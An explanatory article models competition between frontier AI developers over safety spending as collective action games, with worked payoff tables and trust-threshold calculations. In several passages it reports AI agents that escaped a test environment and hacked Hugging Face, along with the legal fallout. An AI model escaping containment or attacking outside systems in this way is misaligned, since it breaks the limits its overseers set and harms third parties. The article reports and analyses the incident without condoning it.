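# Safety investment among competing AI firms as a collective action problem

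## The problem and the games used to describe it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) devote money, staff and time to safety. They test a model before release, secure it against misuse, and sometimes delay or drop it when the tests go badly. This work slows them down while rivals build similar models. A company that alone spends an extra month testing a new model may lose customers and researchers to rivals that release sooner. If every company skips the extra testing for this reason, all of them can end up doing less safety work than they would all have liked.

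Social scientists call this a collective action problem, meaning that all would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In their terms, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work even when this slows it down, and defects if it lets that work slip in order to move faster. "Restraining" and "racing" are plainer words for cooperating and defecting.

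### The firms

Only a few companies are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic makes the Claude models and leads in sales to businesses. It listed on the stock market in November 2026, so it can now raise money from the public. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, describes the listing as the largest debut ever.

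OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which still dominates among consumers, though Pejic thinks its lead is shrinking quickly. The company is still private and loses far more money than Anthropic. Google makes the Gemini models, designs its own chips, runs its own cloud and reaches users through search and phones. Pejic expects these advantages to let Google keep spending more on better models.

According to the same account, Meta (which makes Llama) and SpaceX (which makes Grok) have little influence in the market. Microsoft and Amazon work mostly with models that other companies build.

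Commentators disagree about which firms are in front. Pejic sees a contest between Anthropic and Google. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same score for model quality and described the race as between those two. Neither account gives any firm a comfortable lead.

### Why safety can fall short without a rival

A company has commercial reasons to make a safe product. Buyers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one, accidents damage a firm's reputation, and injured customers sue. If everyone knew the expected harm of every product, firms would invest about as much in safety as society would want.

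AI falls well short of that. Much of the harm falls on people who neither make nor buy the product, which economists call a negative externality. A car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. Similarly, Askell and colleagues point out that a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the defendants, while the buyer is a court. A large enough disaster could also cost more than the firm can pay, and the firm has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond that point.

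Buyers cannot judge how safe a model is. They cannot find a neural network's faults by inspecting it, and even the engineers who trained it can find only some of them that way. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that is a poor method if some accidents are irreversible.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with a single AI provider, so any underinvestment in safety cannot result from a race between providers. Several competing firms, such as travel agencies, pay for access to the provider's model and use it to answer customers. When the model gives bad legal advice, the firms bear the cost. The provider can reduce such errors for all of them by training on more safety data, but it recovers only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates with each firm. It may therefore invest less than the amount that would maximise the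 whole industry's profit. The firms would together be willing to pay for more safety, but the bargaining gives them no way to do so.

Competition among the model's buyers, by contrast, generally leads each to spend more on safety than would be best for industry profit, because having fewer accidents lowers its costs and gives it an edge over the others. So competition does not always depress safety spending. But Tsoy deals with everyday errors and leaves out catastrophic risk, where the worry about racing is greatest.

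### What rivalry adds

Rivalry between developers raises the value of speed. Suppose coming first is worth more than coming second, and second more than third. If one firm cuts its testing, it can expect to finish in a higher place and its rivals in lower ones, which gives them a reason to cut their own testing to catch up. The firms may end up roughly where they started relative to one another, but with all of their systems more dangerous. Askell and colleagues argue that this could continue until even winning is barely worth it.

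This has not happened with medicines, although drug companies also profit from being early. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Those forces set a minimum level of safety that AI mostly lacked when the paper was written.

The argument also assumes that being first is quite valuable, which Askell and colleagues admit could be wrong. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in some industries they do better as a result. But even if no firm can win outright, firms that expect to stay only a little ahead each year still have a reason to hurry.

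Developers could cooperate on safety by all holding to the same standard of testing, and still compete over price, features, staff and research. The distinction between cooperating on safety and ceasing to compete matters because some collective action problems among firms benefit everyone else. A price war hurts the firms in it but helps their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to end one. Pollution hurts the public and may also hurt the polluters. A race to cut safety resembles pollution if the firms themselves would prefer a safer outcome. The games below differ in whether the firms have that preference.

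### Four games for two firms

Two firms each choose to restrain or race. A firm's payoff is R when both restrain, T when it alone races, S when it alone restrains, and P when both race. The letters stand for reward, temptation, sucker and punishment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own.

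The numbers in the table rank the outcomes for one firm, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The other firm ranks them the same way.

| Game | R | T | S | P | Equilibrium | What would solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both race | Different payoffs, or repeated play |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Both restrain, or both race | Confidence that the other will restrain |
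| Deadlock | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Both race | Nothing the firms can agree on; only different payoffs |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | One races, the other restrains | A rule about who yields, or a credible threat to answer racing with racing |

The prisoner's dilemma is named after two suspects whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if they had kept quiet. In the firms' case, racing raises a firm's payoff from 3 to 4 if its rival holds back, and from 1 to 2 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

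A promise does not help, since each firm gains by breaking it, but a penalty would. If the ranks are amounts of money and every racing firm is fined 2, then T falls from 4 to 2, below R at 3, and P falls from 2 to 0, below S at 1. Each firm then does better by showing restraint, whatever its rival does.

Repeated interaction is the other way to sustain cooperation, because a firm that races today may lead its rival to stop holding back later. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985), a study of how states cooperate with no government above them, adds that each side must be able to tell whether the other has cheated and to respond in kind. This condition applies equally to companies.

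In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to chase a hare. No hunter gains by leaving if the others stay, but one who doubts that they will may leave. Similarly, a firm that would gladly show restraint if its rival did will still race if it thinks the rival is likely enough to race. The probability at which its choice changes is its trust threshold.

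In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The game fits the firms if both racing is worse for each firm than being left behind. Oye notes that repeated play can make matters worse, because a driver may refuse to swerve in one round so that opponents fear him in later ones.

Deadlock is the easiest game to overlook. Each firm would rather both raced than both held back, so no bargain between them could leave both better off. The public may still suffer badly, since much of the harm falls on outsiders. A remedy therefore has to change the payoffs, for example through a law, a liability rule or a changed view of the danger.

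Oye relays advice from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that an observer who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why cooperation failed, and one who sees cooperation should consider whether anyone had a reason to cheat. The second part applies to the apparent lull among the leading developers that Siegler described in August 2026 in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. There was no formal agreement to slow down. The lull might have been mutual restraint, but it might equally have been several firms waiting for their own reasons, at a time when the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release.

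### More than two firms

The usual model for larger groups is the public-goods game, in which each player pays for its own contribution and all share the benefit. For example, five firms might each decide whether to put 10 into safety work that helps the whole industry. The work is worth three times what it costs, and all five firms share the benefit equally, including any that paid nothing.

A firm that contributes 10 creates 30 of value, which is split equally among the five firms. The contributor gets 6 back, for a net loss of 4, and each of the other four gains 6. If all five contribute, the total of 50 becomes 150, and each firm receives 30 and nets 20. If none contributes, each nets 0. If four contribute and one holds back, the holdout nets 24 and the others net 14. A firm is therefore 4 better off keeping its money, whatever the others do. If all five firms act on this reasoning, none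 contributes, and each misses out on the 20 it would have netted had they all contributed.

The same problem arises whenever the multiplier is more than one and less than the number of firms. It is worse in a larger group, because with ten firms and the same multiplier of 3, a contributor would get back only 3 of the 10 it put in. In the five-firm case, a fine of more than 4 for holding back would make contributing the better choice.

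This game understates the difficulty for AI firms in one respect, because a contributor loses some money but does not lose its place to a rival. The game also assumes that every contribution helps by the same amount, which may not be true of safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that a single polluter can spoil. If one careless developer could cause a disaster that harms all the others, restraint by four firms out of five might achieve very little. The situation is then closer to a stag hunt with many hunters, where each has to trust all the others to cooperate.

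### Which game the firms are in

Misidentifying the game leads to the wrong remedy. Building trust is the right remedy in an assurance game, but it fails in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains by racing. In a deadlock, building trust would not change the firms' behavior either.

The same decision can be described by different games, depending on how large the danger is. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, looked at the decision to start recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better one, which then does the same. Some start-ups, such as Recursive, pursue this openly, and the large developers are considering it too.

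Suppose a firm gains 1 by starting the process, and each process does expected damage *r* to both firms. Then R = 0, T = 1 − *r*, S = −*r* and P = 1 − 2*r*.

| Danger *r* | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/4 | Deadlock |
| 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 | −3/4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 | −2 | −3/2 | Restraint pays whatever the rival does |

The boundaries are at *r* = 1/2 and *r* = 1. Two firms with identical businesses could therefore believe they are in different games just because they estimate the danger differently.

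Much also depends on whether the risks add up. If self-improving AI is either fatal or harmless no matter how many firms try it, a second process adds no risk, and P becomes 1 − *r*, the same as T. The prisoner's dilemma disappears. Below *r* = 1 both firms are happy to race together, and above it they are in an assurance game.

Conitzer compares the latter to two neighbours who both like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour is lighting candles anyway, the other can't protect the house by going without. His best guess is that sensible people could get into this position out of habit, because small candles had never done any harm and nobody reconsidered when the candles got bigger. He suspects that the truth about AI lies somewhere between the two assumptions.

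A whole race can also be a different game from a single round. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the payoffs in a single round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, which is a deadlock. Over the whole race, unsafe work builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always show restraint can expect a total of 59, while two who always race can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, both players do better if both show restraint, which is not true in a single round.

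One industry can be in more than one game. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six standard games, and found that the average risk fitted three of them. They had asked for generous matching, so the exact figure means little. Their broader pairings are more useful. They match capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. The same developers could be in a prisoner's dilemma over release dates and a stag hunt over testing standards.

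## Five conditions that make cooperation more likely

Customers, courts and regulators usually stop companies from skimping on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that all three may be too weak to do this for AI, so the companies must partly solve the problem among themselves. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make this easier.

### Why outside pressure may be too weak

Market pressure is weak when buyers cannot judge safety and outsiders bear the harm. Liability law helps only if a court can trace the harm to a company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in what they read online, a harm that no single firm causes. Some harms may also fall on future generations, who cannot sue.

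Regulators have trouble measuring a model's risks, so their rules may be too strict or too lax. Companies can also move to a country with looser rules. Progress may be too fast for any of these pressures to work. If one system were suddenly years ahead of the rest, its developer could profit from it long before customers, courts or regulators reacted.

Since Askell and colleagues wrote their paper, California has passed an AI safety law, SB 53, but it has gaps. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

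California's attorney general sued OpenAI anyway, as Scripps News reported in *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. If the state wins, developers will have more reason to fear liability even where no AI law applies.

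### The five conditions

In the table, *p* is the probability, in a firm's own estimate, that its rival will restrain.

| Condition | Meaning | Effect on the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The firm expects its rival to restrain | *p* is high |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both restrain | R is high |
| Low exposure | A firm that restrains alone loses little | S is high |
| Low advantage | A firm that races alone gains little | T is low |
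| Shared downside | Both suffer if both race | P is low |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short summary of the paper, illustrates the conditions with other industries. When European Union rules forced electronics makers to switch to lead-free solder, a firm that complied had low exposure, because a rival that kept using lead could not sell in the EU. Makers of USB connectors have little to gain by departing from the standard, since their plugs would not fit most devices. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies created and paid for a private safety regulator, which shows the effect of a shared downside.

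Customers, courts and regulators affect the same payoffs. Customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S, while fines and damages lower T and P. A firm that wants to show restraint may therefore welcome rules that also bind its rivals. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). But OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, so the request is weak evidence that it was worried about its rivals.

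### The trust threshold

A firm that restrains gets R with probability *p* and S otherwise. If it races, it gets T with probability *p* and P otherwise. Restraint is the better choice if

*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P.

Collecting the terms gives *p*(R − T) > (1 − *p*)(P − S). The left side is what the firm gains by restraining if its rival does too, and the right side is what it loses if its rival races, each multiplied by its probability. In an assurance game both differences are positive, so the condition becomes

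*p* > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The fraction on the right is the trust threshold. The next table starts from one set of payoffs and changes them one at a time.

| Case | R | T | S | P | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Lower exposure | 10 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Larger shared upside | 12 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0.56 |
| Lower advantage | 10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.56 |
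| Worse shared downside | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Higher advantage | 10 | 12 | 0 | 5 | None |

With the starting payoffs, a firm needs to be at least 71 percent sure that its rival will cooperate in order to cooperate itself. Exposure seems to matter most, but only because S, the payoff for cooperating when the rival doesn't, changes by 3 while the other payoffs change by 2. Raising S by 2 would lower the threshold to 60 percent.

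The last row is a prisoner's dilemma. The firm's payoff from restraint is 2 lower than from racing if its rival restrains and 5 lower if its rival races, so the firm does better by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to restrain.

In a footnote, Askell and colleagues write that a higher T and a lower S encourage cooperation, but they seem to have swapped the two payoffs. According to both the inequality and their main text, a lower T and a higher S encourage cooperation.

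The threshold depends only on the differences between payoffs, so a benefit that firms share may not make cooperation more likely. Suppose that careful developers make the public more willing to use AI. If a firm that races alone benefits just as much from this goodwill, R and T rise by the same amount and the threshold does not change.

A shared loss can help even if it hurts careful firms too. Suppose that whenever any firm races, a public backlash lowers every firm's payoff by 2. From the starting point, T falls to 6, P to 3 and S to −2. The difference between P and S is still 5, but racing alone is less attractive, so the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.56.

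*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a catastrophe makes the whole AI industry shrink or collapse for a generation. Making all developers jointly liable for the losses left over from a catastrophe would make their common interest more explicit. A November 2026 lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), already treats the leading firms as a group, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint begins with the Hugging Face attack but also cites incidents involving Anthropic's models, so the five firms are not all being sued over the conduct of just one.

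The threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. Suppose a firm has four rivals, and its restraint is worthwhile only if all four restrain too. If their choices are independent, the firm has to be about 92 percent sure that each rival will restrain to be 71 percent sure that all four will.

### How trust and payoffs affect each other

A change in payoffs can also raise trust. If a new fine lowers T for both firms, each needs less trust than before and knows that the same is true of its rival, so both can expect restraint with more confidence. Trust can also reinforce itself, because a firm that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival more reason to trust it. Suspicion can spread from one firm to the other in the same way.

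Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, derive the same threshold for rivals such as states that may go to war. They also show that a trustworthy firm cannot escape the problem unless it has good reason to trust its rival. Suppose everyone knows that firm A is willing to show restraint if its rival does, but A seriously doubts that firm B is. A will race, and B, foreseeing this, will race too, even if it would have preferred mutual restraint.

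More trust can make restraint less likely. In a game of Chicken with T = 12, R = 10, S = 5 and P = 0, a firm does better by holding back only if the probability *p* that its rival will hold back is below 0.71. A firm that is 90 percent sure of its rival's restraint does better by racing. A firm's public promise of restraint could therefore encourage its rival to speed up.

### Why repetition helps

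Firms release models repeatedly, which changes the threshold. Suppose two firms are in the prisoner's dilemma above, with R = 10, T = 12, S = 0 and P = 5, and that after each round there is some chance of another. Each firm chooses either to race in every round or to restrain until its rival races and then race in every round after that. The table gives a firm's expected total payoffs.

| Chance of another round | Both restrain conditionally | It races, rival restrains conditionally | It restrains conditionally, rival races | Both race | Trust threshold |
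|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 5 | None |
| 0.5 | 20 | 17 | 5 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 32 | 20 | 25 | 0.22 |

If the firms interact only once, racing is always the better choice. With an even chance of another round, a firm that races against a conditional cooperator gets 12 once and then 5 per round, which is worse than the 10 per round it would get by cooperating. This makes the repeated game an assurance game. When the chance of continuing is 0.8, a firm needs to be only 22 percent sure that its rival will cooperate conditionally for cooperation to be the better choice.

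Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers and found a similar pattern. In the first round of the seventh repeated game, when players had some experience, 56 percent of choices were cooperative where the threshold was one half or lower, compared with 16 percent in the other games. But cooperation stayed low in some of the low-threshold games, so a low threshold makes cooperation more likely without guaranteeing it.

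AI firms might not play enough rounds to sustain cooperation. If a single large advance could put one firm permanently ahead, the others would have no later chance to respond, and the situation would be nearly a one-round game.

### Which payoffs people respond to

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, reviewed research on collective action and AI in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*. It found that this research generally makes poor use of the wider social science on collective action, which includes many experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. The review does not settle which payoffs matter most.

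The exact payoffs affect how often people cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, although in theory they should not, because racing (defecting) always yields more. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) cites an experiment by Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini that raised R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6 while holding T at 7, P at 2 and S at 1. Cooperation rose from 23 to 60 percent. This is consistent with the idea that a shared upside encourages cooperation, but raising R also reduced the advantage of defecting against a cooperator (T − R) from 4 to 1.

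In *Risk and Temptation* (2018), Mengel compared 96 games with more than 3,500 participants and concluded that fear of being exploited deters people from cooperating more than the temptation to exploit others does. In LSE Business Review, Mengel recommended that policymakers try to reduce the risk of cooperating. For AI firms, that would mean giving priority to low exposure, so that a firm loses little if it invests in safety and its competitors don't.

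Later work casts doubt on this advice. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Mengel's data in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, keeping only games in which mutual cooperation gave the highest combined payoff and the usual ranking of payoffs held. The effect of exposure was no longer significant. They then ran three experiments with 1,993 people, varying each incentive separately in two of the experiments. Exposure again had no significant effect, and temptation reduced cooperation only when participants played several games with different payoffs. The most reliable influence was the gap between the payoffs for mutual cooperation (R) and mutual defection (P).

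That gap does not appear in the trust threshold. People seem to care about the joint result as well as their own best reply. Company boards may care less about the joint result than participants playing for small sums do, so the finding only modestly supports stressing shared gains and losses to AI firms.

### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies and match each to the conditions it could improve.

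| Strategy | Examples | Conditions it could improve |
|---|---|---|
| Promote accurate beliefs | Explain the risks, and make shared concerns widely known | All five |
| Collaborate on research | Joint safety research, common benchmarks and shared datasets | All five |
| Open development to oversight | Explain release decisions, admit visitors, and reward outsiders who find faults | High trust, low exposure, low advantage and, if firms open up gradually, shared downside |
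| Reward high standards | Praise and criticism, fines, or early access to new computing power | All five |

The list of conditions gives little help in choosing between strategies, since almost every strategy matches almost every condition. It is more useful to calculate how each strategy changes the payoffs. For example, joint research that speeds up safety work raises both R and S, because a firm that shows restraint loses less time whatever its rival does. If R and S each rise by 1 from their starting values, the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.57.

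*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommends joint safety research, on the grounds that developers have an incentive to beat their competitors, whatever they say publicly about responsibility. Companies would have to choose such projects carefully. Askell and colleagues warn that joint work must comply with antitrust law and that research results can be hard to separate from a firm's product plans.

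Accurate beliefs and openness help firms cooperate only if the truth is reassuring. If firms have overestimated how careful the others are, better information will lower trust. Openness could still be worthwhile, because it would give a careless firm a reason to improve before others saw its practices. A careful firm would also learn when its trust was misplaced.

A large enough fine makes firms cooperate even if they don't trust each other, though penalties also have drawbacks. In Tsoy's model of a single AI provider, a minimum safety standard increases safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

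### Where the model is too simple

Real firms have more than two options. One might cut its testing by a tenth, and its rivals may not notice or may not think it worth responding to. Several small cuts could then add up to a race that no firm openly started. But intermediate options also allow firms to build trust in small steps. Askell and colleagues suggest that firms open up to one another gradually, so that none has much to gain by cheating at any one stage.

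The model also treats racing as a deliberate choice. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" before the Hugging Face attack that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign is a choice, but a firm that is trying to be careful can still miss one, and more trust between firms would not fix that. Liability might, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has more reason to look for warning signs.

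Firms also can't observe one another clearly. Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised. Anyone can check whether a company has published a document, but rivals have a much harder time finding out how much testing it does in private, or how well it does that testing.

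In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one mistake can permanently stop two willing cooperators from cooperating. Suppose firm A holds back, but firm B wrongly concludes that A is racing and starts racing in response. A does not know about B's mistake, so it takes B's behaviour as a sign of bad intentions and starts racing too, which seems to confirm B's suspicion. Making mistakes rarer does not remove the danger, because firms then find a bad sign more convincing when one does appear.

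The outcome is better when each side knows what the other has seen. A can then recognise B's mistake and keep showing restraint until B realises the mistake. The players in the model think only about the current round, which makes them less patient than many companies. Still, the result suggests that firms should tell one another when they suspect cheating, instead of quietly responding in kind.

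Askell and colleagues assume in most of their analysis that AI firms are motivated only by profit. They do not believe this of real companies, but use the assumption to study something close to a worst case, because they think other motives rarely push against safety. They also warn that treating firms as purely profit-driven can help to make them so.

That seems too optimistic. Staff at one company may believe that their rivals are reckless and that the world would be safer if their own company won. They would then lose more than money if a rival won, so their exposure would be higher, and they might race for public-spirited reasons. The paper concedes in a footnote that hostility between firms can have this effect.

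If late entrants can catch up easily, being first is worth less, so T is lower and S is higher. Moving T from 8 to 7 and S from 0 to 2 reduces the threshold from 0.71 to 0.50. A firm far ahead can also delay a release for testing with less risk of losing its lead, while close rivals have more reason to skimp on safety. OpenAI promised in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project sharing its values came close to building highly capable general AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Such a promise could reduce the pressure to race in the final stage, but only if OpenAI was willing to judge a rival safe enough to deserve its help.

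## Models in which each firm chooses its safety level once

In the games described so far, each firm had two options and all firms were equally able. Several formal models let firms choose how much safety work to do, and some also let them differ in ability. Each firm still chooses only once, so it cannot respond to a rival's choice.

### The highest score wins

Many later models start from the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

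Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and it chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.5 and safety 0.9 scores 0.6, so it loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8.

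Only the winner builds its AI, and the winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If it does not, there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. In the example, the risk of disaster is 60 percent, although the more capable team would have run a risk of only 10 percent.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The team's enmity, *e*, is how much it minds a rival's safe win. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. Even a firm on good terms with its rivals would have high enmity if losing the race would ruin it.

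The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which rarely changes the winner if µ is 10 but nearly always does if µ is 0.1. In every version of the model, risk falls as µ rises and as enmity falls.

### How large a lead a careful firm needs

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *x*, the follower can win only with a safety level just below *x* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then about *x* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *x*(1 − *e*). Undercutting the leader therefore pays if

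*x* − *d* > *x*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *x* > *d*/*e*.

So the leader can choose safety of at most *d*/*e*, which matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

| Lead *d* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 83% |

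In the second row, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.8 would lose. The follower could win with a level just under 0.5, for a payoff of almost 0.5, compared with 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.5 instead, the follower gets 0.2 whether it undercuts or stays behind, so it has no reason to undercut.

A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be fully safe. With a smaller lead, it has to take risks, even though the follower never builds anything. The leading AI firms are close in capability, which is the dangerous case in this model.

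### What firms know about one another's capabilities

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. With no information, teams do not know even their own capability. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

With *n* teams, a team that knows nothing has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If it lowers its safety level *x* by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *xe* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by *d*/*n*. The two effects balance at *x* = µ/(*en*), so with two teams, *e* = 1 and µ = 2, both teams choose complete safety (*x* = 1).

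With private information, a team of capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For the same two teams, this is half of each team's capability. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they are probably behind.

Public information about capabilities can lead to more or less safety than private information. Suppose the two capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. With private information, the leader thinks it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.9. With public information, it knows its lead is only 0.1, so its safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk of disaster rises from 10 to 90 percent. But if the capabilities are 1 and 0.2, public information raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.8, because the follower can see that it is too far behind to compete.

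Averaged over all the capabilities that teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Teams | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 0% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

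Ignorance is never the most dangerous case, but public information is safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low, as the third and fourth rows show. Armstrong and colleagues therefore overstate their result in the abstract, where they write that danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. They acknowledge the exception later in the paper.

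The model also leaves out luck, since the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes. The paper is about two states building a dangerous military technology, but the mathematics would also apply to two firms. A number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how reliably a better score wins. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and more than 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

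The case against public information is weaker when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If a small cut in safety barely changes the odds, two close rivals have little reason to undercut each other, and a distant follower that knows its position still holds back from cutting safety. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6. They expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. Openness about capabilities would then be helpful at first and harmful later. This advice is hard to apply because decisiveness is difficult to measure, as they concede.

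Their historical cases give it only modest support. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production. The United States believed it was behind and had built more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965. The case suggests that fear of being behind speeds up a race, but it doesn't show how many precautions either side dropped.

These results concern knowledge of capabilities. Firms in these models can work out how careful their rivals will be, so the results are not evidence against letting outsiders inspect a company's safety testing. Armstrong and colleagues also warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

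### When the loser's safety matters too

In the original model, a losing team never builds anything, so its carelessness harms nobody. But AI firms that fall behind still release models, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels.

Risk rises as the loser's safety level is given more weight. Suppose enmity is at its maximum of 1 and neither side knows its capability. A side that would choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's level counted will choose 0.4 if both count equally, because half of the effect of its care now goes to making its rival's project safe, which it does not value. High decisiveness raises the risk further, and a race that combines it with a heavy weight on the loser's safety level can become extremely dangerous even when enmity is fairly low.

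### Whether more rivals make the race more dangerous

In the original model, adding teams never lowers the risk when information is public or absent. When information is private, the effect depends on µ. Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent when µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5, but lowers it from 2 to 0.5 percent when µ is 6. The risk falls in the second case because only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

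Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding firms increases the danger. Their firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at or above the human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

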